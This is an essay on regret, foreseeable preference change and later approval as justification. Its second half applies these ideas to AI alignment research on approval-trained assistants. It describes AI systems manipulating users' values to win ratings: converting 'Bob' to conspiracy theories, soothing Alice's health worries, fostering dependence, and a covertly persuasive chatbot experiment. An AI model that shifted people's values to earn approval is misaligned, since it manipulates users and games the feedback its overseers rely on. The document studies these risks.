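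Bernard Williams comes closer to saying that a later verdict can justify a choice. In his essay *Moral Luck*, he imagines a painter called Gauguin who leaves his family to live as an artist, though he cares about their claims on him. Gauguin can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success could justify his decision. If Gauguin succeeds, his life will get much of its meaning from the choice, so his most basic regrets can't be about having made it. If he turns out to be a poor painter, his most basic regrets will be about that choice. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from painting, his decision will be neither justified nor shown to be wrong, because he will never find out whether he could have succeeded as a painter.

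Wallace reads Williams as arguing that because Gauguin can't regret his decision, it was justified. He rejects this inference for the same reason as in the young mother's case. On Carla Bagnoli's reading, Gauguin's artistic projects gave him good reason to leave, which explains why he need not later regret leaving. Wallace replies that he can't see what would have justified the decision before anyone knew whether Gauguin would succeed. Neither reading gives the no-regret test much support. If Bagnoli is right, the lack of regret results from the justification and doesn't provide it. If Wallace is right, Williams does argue from a lack of regret to justification, but the argument fails.

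Williams also holds that success may justify the choice to Gauguin himself, but that his family can still properly complain. The outcome would pass a no-regret test applied only to Gauguin, but might fail if the test also covered his wife.

The essay also introduces agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own past actions or actions they took part in. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, even a passenger, and may want to make amends. Friends will rightly try to console him, but they would have doubts about a driver who recovered too easily. He regrets a terrible outcome, but his regret is no evidence that he drove badly. Williams adds that a person with two conflicting duties may feel agent-regret whichever she fulfils, without wishing, all things considered, that she had chosen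 the other.

Williams's most general objection is to an idea he finds in John Rawls, that rational people act so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. This idea treats the later self as a judge with settled standards, but those standards partly result from the earlier choices. So people can't guarantee what point of view they will have when they feel their deepest regrets.

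### When each choice produces its own judge

Two examples from the philosopher Krister Bykvist show how this affects the no-regret test. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) describes the reverse case, in which a person will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Suppose that after each choice, the person rates both lives out of 10.

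| Choice | Later rating of the life chosen | Later rating of the other life | No-regret test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach in Oxford | 10 | 4 | Pass |
| Play the fiddle in Sweden | 10 | 4 | Pass |
| Marry | 4 | 10 | Fail |
| Stay single | 4 | 10 | Fail |

Both careers pass the test and both marital choices fail it, so the test gives no guidance in either case. Passing both careers is not a problem for a standard meant only to set a minimum, since both may well be good enough. Failing both marital choices is more of a problem, because the person has to make one of them.

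Joyce (2009) distinguishes two rules against choosing an option that a person knows she will regret. The strong rule forbids every such choice, which here would rule out both marrying and staying single. The weak rule forbids such a choice only if some alternative would bring no regret, so here it permits either. Joyce writes about regret that sets in as soon as a person decides, but the same rules could apply to regret that comes years later.

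The test does give guidance when a person would later favor the same option whichever one she chose. If Harman will be glad to have worked on her paper, and would regret not having done so, that seems a good reason to work. She considers a general principle of this kind and finds that none of her cases refute it. The principle would fail if there were reasonable aversions, like reasonable attachments, that made it reasonable to regret even the best choice. She leaves open whether there are any. Even torture isn't a clear example, because someone who endured it to save her child could hardly regret it reasonably.

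Comparing how glad or regretful each self would be can break the ties in favor of the worse choice. Harman gives a counterexample to choosing what one would be most glad of. Mary has four children and is only just coping, and a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will find the thought of the child not existing unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence. She would be gladder of the worse choice because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

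Bykvist proposes counting only how a person feels about a life while she is living it, and ignoring her feelings about lives she never led. This rule still leaves both pairs in the table tied, but it can give a different answer from minimising regret. Suppose the person would rate marriage 6 and single life 10 if she married, and would rate single life 3 and marriage 5 if she stayed single. She would regret marrying more than staying single, because the gap between her ratings would be 4 if she married and 2 if she didn't. Bykvist's rule nevertheless favours marriage, because she would rate married life 6 while living it and single life only 3 while living that.

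This calculation assumes that the two selves use the same scale. Williams sees no reason to think there is a common measure for comparing one set of preferences and their fulfilment with a quite different set. The fiddler's 10 and the philosopher's 10 may be no more comparable than top marks from two schools with different examiners.

The table also includes only one later self for each life. Bricker's *Prudence* describes a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust and believes he wasted his time. His choices might pass the no-regret test at forty and fail it at seventy-five. Philosophers disagree about how to score such a life. In an example from *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025), a period of life gets 10 from the self who lives through it and −3 from another self. The period is worth 7 if both attitudes count and 10 if only the first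 does.

### Arntzenius on regret that people can foresee

The no-regret idea is more plausible as a rule for deciding than as a verdict on what has already happened. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes a maxim from Edith Piaf's song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He makes it precise in a principle called Desire Reflection:

$$\text{Des}_{t_1}(X) = E_{t_1}\left[\text{Des}_{t_2}(X)\right]$$

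The left side is how desirable $X$ is to the person now, all things considered. The right side is how desirable she expects to find it later, averaged over the possibilities. If Alice thinks that after reading the reviews she is equally likely to value a week at a lake at 4 or at 8, she should value it at 6 now.

The principle allows for changes of taste, so a person can prefer bananas today and know she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she should not want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for the same lunch.

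Arntzenius supports the principle with the example of a customer who gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside her door. Today she would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead of juice the day after tomorrow. She knows that tomorrow she will want the juice again and will pay 10 cents to switch back. The merchant can take 20 cents from her and leave her with the drink she would have had anyway. If she sees this coming, she can refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds such foreseeable switches in desire deeply worrying.

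He relies only on a weaker version, which forbids mismatches that arise purely from learning new evidence. To defend it, he imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and values as you, then learns something she isn't allowed to tell you. She can only advise you on what to do, and you should surely take her advice. A future self who differs from you only in knowing more is in the same position as this friend.

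The weak principle is plausible because it applies only when the person's basic values stay the same and she responds rationally to what she learns. It can fail if she loses memories, as Arntzenius notes. The blog post *Desire Reflection* restricts a similar principle to later desires that are rational responses to new information, which excludes desires caused by a blow to the head. Under those restrictions, the principle follows from the corresponding principle for beliefs.

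The weak principle also allows for bad luck. Alice can foresee a 10% chance that a storm will make her wish she had gone to the mountains. But if she averages over the forecasts she might see, she expects to value the week by the sea exactly as much as she does now, so she can book it without violating the principle. The principle therefore supports a test of predicted regret much better than a test of felt regret.

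Harman's cases threaten the full version, which would require a girl who has decided to conceive to share the mother's later preference beforehand. The weak version survives because that preference comes from love and not from evidence. Harman notes that her examples don't refute a simple rule against doing what one will regret, since the people in them are glad. That rule would be false only if reasonable aversions exist. So foreseeable regret is a better reason to reject a choice than foreseeable gladness is to make one. This supports using expected regret as a warning, but not accepting every outcome that a person doesn't regret.

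### Choosing without knowing what the later self will want

Desire Reflection assumes that people can form expectations about their later desires. L. A. Paul argues that transformative experiences are a problem for this assumption, because they teach people something they could not have imagined beforehand and may also change what they value. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone who has never had a child can't work out what it would be like for her, so she can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each future and choosing the better one. Paul suggests that she can instead choose based on whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

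Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, objects that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance. Even if it were not, she argues, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what other people say about the value of these experiences. One reply draws on Harman's own earlier work. Parents are glad that their children exist, but they may not realise that this gladness would be reasonable even if having children had made their lives worse, so they may recommend parenthood too readily.

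This is a serious problem if the woman only asks parents whether they are glad. It is less serious if she asks how well they slept, what happened to their friendships and what they gave up, because love for a child distorts those answers less. But she can't learn from these answers how much she would care about sleep or friendships once she became a parent.

Richard Pettigrew's work addresses that difficulty more directly. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) points out that it arises because people can choose courses of action that they know are very likely to change their values. Pettigrew proposes that a person should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. For an option $A$, this could be written as

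$$V(A) = w_p\,U_p(A) + w_n\,U_n(A) + w_f\,U_{f,A}(A)$$

Here $U_p$ and $U_n$ are the ratings from the past and present selves, and $U_{f,A}$ is the rating from the future self that $A$ would produce. The weights $w$ add up to 1.

Suppose Bykvist's philosopher used to be a keen musician. His past self rates Oxford 3 and Sweden 7, his present self rates them 6 and 5, and each future self gives its own life 10. With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.4 for the present and 0.4 for the future, Oxford scores 7.0 and Sweden 7.4, so he should take up the fiddle in Sweden. The future selves' ratings are equal, so his earlier love of music decides the result. If he lowers the past weight to 0.1 and raises the present weight to 0.5, Oxford scores 7.3 and Sweden 7.2.

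One objection is that a merchant could exploit someone who decides in this way. If she gives most weight to the selves nearest to her in time, the weights will shift as she ages, and she may pay to make a choice and pay again to reverse it, like the customer at the juice stand. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational. Two flatmates with different tastes could lose money to the same merchant if one ordered coffee and the other changed the order back to juice, though neither is irrational. The reply's success depends on how closely a person's selves at different times resemble separate people. If she has strong reason to keep her plans consistent over the years, the lost money still counts against her way of deciding.

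## When the AI changes the person who judges

The values of Bykvist's philosopher and Harman's young mother changed because of their own choices. An AI system that advises someone for months can also change her values. If developers train the system to win her final approval, the easiest way to do so may be to change what she values.

Suppose Alice rates her assistant at the end of every summer, and most of the hotels it can find are noisy. It can earn a better rating by finding a quiet one, or by talking up nightlife until she no longer minds the noise. As with exaggeration, nobody has to plan the second method, because training reinforces whatever earns high ratings. If Alice is easily influenced, training will favor the second method over searching for a quiet hotel. Showing her all the facts before she rates the trip wouldn't help, because she has no false beliefs about the hotel. The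 hindsight training that Liang and colleagues tested doesn't address this, since it assumes her preferences stay the same.

### A model in which the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards under one fixed rule. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a person who can change:

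$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible world states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the AI can take, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would assign when the AI takes action $a_t$ and the world moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and the person. Since it depends on $a_t$, the AI's actions can change both the world and the person.

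A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as her beliefs, moods and preferences. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a shopper who has learned that her television lacks 8K resolution from one who has stopped caring about resolution. Carroll and colleagues defend this choice on the practical ground that existing methods of learning rewards already fail to separate beliefs, moods and preferences, and may treat people's clicks as evidence that they like clickbait.

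The same step can earn different rewards from different cognitive states. This causes no trouble if one policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. If no policy is, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, all of it scored by one cognitive state $\theta$. In an ambiguous case, every policy falls short of the best available by the standards of at least one $\theta$:

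$$\text{for every } \pi \text{ there is a } \theta \in \Theta \text{ with } \ EU_\theta(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi')$$

Anyone who then calls a policy the best has decided whose evaluation counts.

Their paper opens with an example about another Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier or later instructions. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health because that satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied and endorses the way it influenced her, but she would have been horrified had she foreseen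 this at the start.

### Three scores for the same policy

Bob's case is simple enough to calculate. At each step an AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. The two Bobs assign these rewards to a single step:

| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
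|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob and the believer each also rate what the AI does when Bob holds the other's views. Original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while the believer wants the AI always to show it, even if he stops believing.

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the AI shows him conspiracy theories three times. He is still himself when the first batch arrives, and a believer from then on. The score depends on which Bob does the scoring:

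| Values used | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ($\theta_0$) | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | 30 |
| Moment by moment ($\theta_t$) | −100 | +100 | +100 | 100 | 30 |
| Final ($\theta_H$) | +100 | +100 | +100 | 300 | 30 |

The last row is the no-regret test as a number, because the person Bob has become judges everything that happened. He regrets none of it, not even the first step, which he hated at the time.

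If the test only sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, it passes both policies. A Bob whom the AI left alone would be glad of that too. Each Bob also has zero regret in the technical sense, because he got the best course available by his own final values. So the test doesn't stop the AI from converting him. If developers train the AI to maximise the final score, it will convert him, because that scores 300 and leaving him alone scores 30. It would convert him even if there were only one step, with scores of 100 and 10.

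Scoring moment by moment gives original Bob some protection, whereas the final score ignores his objections, however strong they are. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so conversion scores higher only from the third step. If he rated the first showing at −1,000 instead of −100, it would score higher only from the thirteenth. But the believer could raise his ratings in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't return from the second to the first. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises moment-by-moment reward will bring about the change, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

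### Eight notions of alignment

Scoring by Bob's initial values removes the AI's reason to convert him only if he is not already a believer when the AI learns his values. If he is, the AI has reason to keep him one, and to reconvert him if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic case in which developers train a therapy chatbot on the preferences of a patient who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

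They compare eight notions of alignment and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Notion | Values that score each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | Shifting her towards values that are easier to satisfy pays |
| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Any influence that ends in approval can pay |
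| Initial reward | Those she held at the start | It locks her in, and may still push her away from those values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held at that step without the AI | It gives up on any improvement beyond that path, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds at that step, but the AI must leave her values to develop as they would have without it | Inaction is often the only policy left |
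| Myopic reward | Those she holds at that step, with no regard for later ones | Quick influence still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it may lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Inaction is often the only policy left |

Serving someone's values can drive her away from them when getting what she wants changes her. Parfit's would-be poet, for example, would hate the life he longs for.

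Recommender systems that learn from clicks as they arrive come close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to final reward, because people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

Myopic reward takes the approach of Farquhar and colleagues' MONA to its limit by making the system optimize only for the current step. This removes any influence that takes time to increase reward, as Bob's conversion does under real-time reward. It doesn't remove clickbait, which earns a click at once and makes the user distrust the recommendations later. A longer horizon prevents clickbait, and YouTube experimented with one partly for that reason. But it also lets a system find slower methods, such as building up an addiction, so no single horizon prevents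 both.

### Why the cautious rule recommends inaction

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, avoids choosing between a person's selves by giving each of them a veto. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reachable set of values rates it at least as highly as a policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

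Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. ParetoUD accepts a passing policy unless another passing policy is better by one set of values and at least as good by the rest. Bob's final approval is not enough under this rule, because Bob as he was before the AI arrived also has to agree.

Inaction always passes because the rule compares each policy with inaction. Any other policy has to satisfy selves who may want opposite things. Each time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, it lowers his total by 110 points on his original values, so any policy that might show him one fails. ParetoUD recommends the default in four of the paper's five small examples. In the fifth, a man wants to drink more water but always drinks less than he aims to. ParetoUD recommends frightening him about dehydration until he sets himself a higher target, and all his possible selves approve. Carroll and colleagues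 mark this result as hard to assess, but it shows that a rule that can forbid help can still allow manipulation.

Values that a person may never hold can also rule out a policy. Suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories and would go on believing them if left alone, but a patient chatbot could talk him out of them. The attempt would fail the test because it conflicts with his values as a believer, whatever he thought of it afterwards. A more persuasive AI could produce more sets of values, and each new set can rule out policies but can't make others pass. The rule is therefore strictest for the most capable tutors and therapists, which may be right for safety but leaves them little to do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

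### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think that trying to prevent influence is hopeless, because any system people use regularly will affect what they want. In *Constructive Alignment* they propose to govern influence instead. Their model separates the person's beliefs, $b_t$, from her preferences, $\theta_t$, whereas the DR-MDP combines them. It also separates the AI's actions from how the product presents them, and designers control the presentation. The system may only use policies that satisfy several constraints.

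One constraint is their limit on dissatisfaction in hindsight, which is a version of the endorsement test:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ is her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, $\tau$, judged by her preferences at the final time $T$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the tolerance. This constraint is useful against a system that serves momentary wants, such as one that keeps Alice scrolling through hotels every evening until she wishes she had the time back. It doesn't protect Bob because, once converted, he would change nothing about what happened. His dissatisfaction is zero and his conversion passes at any tolerance, so the protection has to come from the other constraints.

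A limit on influence addresses his case most directly. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance. The total of $\Delta_\theta$ over time must stay within a budget $B$, and its value at any one time must not exceed a cap $\delta_{\max}$. Write 0 for original Bob and 1 for the believer, and let the baseline be doing nothing. Showing conspiracy theories at all three steps puts him at a distance of 0 at the start and 1 after each step, which makes a total of 3. A budget of 2 would rule that out. But the AI could wait one step and then convert him, which uses exactly 2 and still earns a final-values score of 100, against 30 for doing nothing. A cap below 1 would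 stop a certain conversion at any time.

A weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. If an AI had a one-in-ten chance of converting Bob completely, the distance would be only 0.1. If a political chatbot pushed each user to one extreme or the other with equal probability, the average might not move, even though every user had changed. A designer could fix this by measuring the distance for each possible course of events and then averaging those distances.

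A further constraint is that the expected factual error in each belief that feeds into the person's preferences must not grow from one step to the next. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, and it targets what is wrong with his conversion better than a general limit on change does. But its scope is narrow. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements and advise caution where the evidence is thin. An assistant that gave Alice a taste for gambling without misinforming her about the odds would still satisfy the constraint.

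Under the constraint on lost options, the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should favour policies that keep her future choices open, including her ability to form new beliefs and preferences. For Alice, this might mean a refundable room. This constraint makes up for a weakness in the endorsement constraint, since people tend to grow fonder of choices they can't reverse, as Gilbert and Ebert's students did, and so may not miss the options they have lost. Kanwal and Tran describe it only in words, though they write the other constraints as inequalities.

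They also want a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values to support one another. A system can achieve that in a bad way, by talking someone out of a commitment that conflicts with her wants instead of helping her keep it. The assistant that soothed away Alice's worries about her health would do well by this measure. Only the limit on influence would rule it out, or the limit on error if it misled her about the risks.

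### The missing baseline and the missing measurement

All of this depends on quantities that Kanwal and Tran acknowledge leaving open. They present the framework as a sketch for others to develop, and they report no experiments with it.

The choice of baseline matters most. Kanwal and Tran suggest little or no intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics would be 2 out of 10 without any tutor, 6 with a human tutor and 7 with an AI tutor. The AI tutor shifts that interest by 5 points compared with no tutor but by only 1 point compared with a human tutor, so it exceeds a cap of 2 only against the first baseline. A company could exploit this freedom by comparing its video feed with a rival's equally addictive one, which would bring its measured influence close to zero. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is also wrong for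 people whose preferences are already on a harmful course, for example because of addiction or discrimination. But to identify those people, someone has to judge which preferences are harmful, and the framework doesn't supply that judgment.

Endorsement is just as hard to specify. To calculate $D_{\text{refl}}$, designers must decide how to detect dissatisfaction, which parts of the past count as open to revision, and how to combine judgments based on different layers of preference. Alice might be glad she had the fast food as a treat but ashamed because she had promised to look after herself. The date $T$ also matters. Kanwal and Tran use a single date for simplicity, but mention that designers could require endorsement over a longer period instead.

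Asking people whether they endorse an outcome also affects their answers. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that the wording and order of questions help create the preferences a survey records. If the assistant that influenced Alice also conducts the survey, it can influence her answer a second time. An independent survey would avoid this second influence, but Alice's answer would still reflect the first.

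### What could make a change in values legitimate

Carroll and colleagues show why no formula of the kind they studied can settle the matter. They retell Bob's story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she rates nudges at +100 and their absence at −100, even for times when she is tired. The numbers and transitions are identical to Bob's, so a formula based only on them must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who would protect Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana, perhaps because they think her energetic self represents her better.

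People might distinguish the cases by what the new values are or by how the person acquired them. Judging the new values requires an outside theory of which values are good, and the regret and endorsement tests were meant to avoid needing one. It is therefore more attractive to look at how the person acquired the values.

The philosopher Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences is an example. In the fable he used, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. His desire shrinks to fit what he can get, though he has learned nothing about the grapes and didn't choose to change what he wants. An assistant could produce the same effect by showing Alice only cheap, noisy hotels until she stopped wanting anything better. She would feel no regret, but her contentment would be poor evidence that the hotels were acceptable. Offering her a quiet hotel again could show whether her old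 preference returns.

Adaptation isn't always a defect, though. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has fitted her desires to her options, but few people would dismiss her love of chess. Adaptation is more a reason to suspect a preference than to reject it, and the suspicion is stronger when whoever removed the options benefits from the new preference.

*Who's in Charge?* offers a more recent account, based on authenticity. It treats values as deep guiding principles that each person has to discover for herself. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead him about whether the land is forest or scrub. It could also leave his factual beliefs intact but pressure him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Such pressure would make his judgement inauthentic, whichever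 way it pushed him. The paper also classifies conversations on a scale. At the best end, the AI helps a user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At the worst, she systematically hands over moral judgement to the AI, for instance by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

This account judges the AI by how it influences people, whatever conclusion they reach. It works only if the person had some values of their own before the AI arrived. But if Kanwal and Tran are right that people construct preferences through interaction, parents, schools and advertisers have already shaped everyone's values, and it isn't obvious why only a chatbot's influence should count as inauthentic.

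Education, therapy and advertising are hard cases for these ideas. A good chemistry teacher deliberately gives bored pupils an interest they didn't ask for. This may conflict with the pupils' initial values, and a strict limit on influence, measured against no teaching, would forbid it. The pupils' later gratitude can't justify the teaching, because a cult that raises children also produces grateful adults. The difference seems to be that the chemistry pupils gain the means to check and reject what the teacher says. Authenticity fits this case fairly well, and the researchers accept that children may properly defer to their parents' guidance.

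In therapy the patient usually asks to change, so her initial values support the process even if they don't support every step. She can normally choose the goal, and she can leave. *Who's in Charge?* points out that doctors control both a patient's treatment and much of what she understands about it. This power could harm her, and training and professional ethics are meant to limit that risk. A therapy chatbot may have the same power without those safeguards. If its developers also train it on the patient's approval, the training may reward it for making her dependent, since a dependent patient may approve of it warmly.

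Advertising is the hardest of the three to sort. An advertisement that truthfully announces a quiet hotel changes Alice's beliefs but not her values. One that links a hotel with glamorous people may change what she wants without telling her anything false. Her new wish isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, because nobody has taken an option away, and she may enjoy the hotel and never regret it. The objection is that the hotel chose her new desire for its own profit, by a method that gives her no reason to have it. People are much less troubled by the same method in an anti-smoking campaign, which suggests that they also care about what a change leads to.

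Examining how someone acquired her values therefore can't replace every judgment about their content, but it does distinguish many cases that her final approval doesn't. The most useful evidence that a change was legitimate seems to be that the person could follow the reasons for it, knew that someone was trying to influence her, and remained able to go back. The converted Bob may be delighted with his new values even if he meets none of these conditions.

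### What chatbots do to users' values

Real conversations provide little direct evidence of an AI changing users' values, because a successful change leaves few traces. *Who's in Charge?* found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in 1.5 million conversations. It treats expressions of regret or resentment as signs of such a distortion, and someone who has fully adopted a new value has no reason to express either. It did find a severe potential for distortion in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe potential for distorting their value judgements. Users may simply like handing over hard questions, but a developer who trained on those ratings would reward an AI for answering them.

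Experiments can measure people's moral judgments before and after they talk to an AI. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated the act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Forty-seven participants rated the scenarios again about two weeks later.

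| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No persuasion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes are statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the last. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the offender were weaker and inconsistent.

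Regression to the mean could also explain some of the movement. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement without any persuasion, because some of them were extreme by chance, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The stable control average doesn't exclude this effect, because it began near the middle, where falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. If the correlation between first and second ratings was 0.7 and the general average was 5.5, regression alone would take the high ratings from 7.48 to about 6.89, nearly all of the observed fall, and the low ones from 3.19 to about 3.88, roughly half of the observed rise. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a trial that assigned the direction of persuasion at random would be more convincing. Until someone runs one, the movement towards strictness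 is the stronger of the two results.

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice persuasion and still find it no more convincing than small talk. Even noticing may not protect people. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even after a warning about the bias. They also cite one in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the reverse of what happens to Bob.

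Even if the shifts are real, the ratings can't show whether they were legitimate. Some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument, while others may have given way to a fluent and persistent chatbot. Experimenters could begin to separate these cases by telling participants afterwards what the chatbot's instructions were, showing them both of their ratings, and asking which one they stand by.

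## Later approval as a justification for acting without consent

If every participant in Teng and colleagues' experiment had stood by their new ratings, the chatbot would still have tried to change their minds without telling them. An outcome can be acceptable even if nobody had the right to produce it in that way. Philosophers have discussed this difference mainly in connection with paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for her own good. Some justify such interference partly or wholly by the person's later approval. If later approval is enough to justify interference, an assistant that can predict Alice's approval doesn't need her permission.

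### Three accounts of later approval

Dworkin starts with children. A parent who restricts a child, he says, is betting that the child will eventually recognise the restriction as wise. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what he welcomes now.

Dworkin is more cautious about adults. He thinks that forcing someone to do what she would do if she were fully rational still interferes with her freedom. He relies instead on two other kinds of consent. One is actual consent in advance, as when Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. The other is hypothetical consent. Dworkin thinks rational people would accept some interference as a kind of insurance, particularly against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible. They might accept a compulsory waiting period before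 suicide, for example, but not an absolute ban. The authorities would bear a heavy burden of proof and would have to use the least restrictive method, even if it cost more.

Dworkin returns to later approval when he discusses a driver who knows the risks but thinks fastening a seat belt is too much trouble. He expects that after a serious accident, this driver would admit the inconvenience hadn't been so bad. But most drivers who skip the belt on a given day get home safely and have no reason to change their minds. Dworkin's prediction covers only the unlucky ones, so it has the same weakness as judging Alice's booking by the storm.

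In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks what people would agree to in the "original position", an imagined meeting where they choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in that society. He argues that they would let others act for them when their own reason fails. The decision-maker should follow the person's settled preferences, as long as these aren't irrational. If those preferences are unknown, the decision-maker should secure the things that anyone would want whatever else they wanted. The decision-maker must also be able to argue that the person will accept the decision once she develops or recovers her reason.

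For Rawls, then, expected approval is necessary but not sufficient. Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gives consent a larger role and looks for a necessary and sufficient condition based on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes the central part of her condition. The person must consent explicitly before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards to do so if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

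The last option covers people who would approve but never say so. It also raises a question about people who approve only because they are missing a fact. Suppose Alice is grateful for a booking that her assistant made without asking, but would be furious if she learned that the assistant took a commission. If silent people count as consenting because they would approve if informed, then Alice's approval should not count, because she would withdraw it if informed.

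### When the interference produces the approval

Rawls uses an example to show why later approval isn't enough. Two people in full possession of their reason hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Some psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and afterwards both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says nobody may do this to them, because otherwise people could assault anyone's convictions as long as they could expect consent later.

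Before the swap, each person rejects the belief that the other holds, and afterwards each accepts it. Their approval shows only that the process worked. It can't show that the process improved anyone's beliefs, since one person moved in each direction. Rawls therefore also requires that the person's reason or will has evidently failed, and that the interference respects justice and her more lasting aims. The first requirement rules out the conversions whatever the two people say afterwards.

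Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that the brainwashing objection applies equally to advance consent. Someone could also brainwash a person into consenting beforehand, yet nobody concludes that advance consent is worthless. Consent given before or after an act counts only if it came about in the right way. Brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties, whereas a pedestrian pulled back from an unsafe bridge still has to use his to decide whether he minds.

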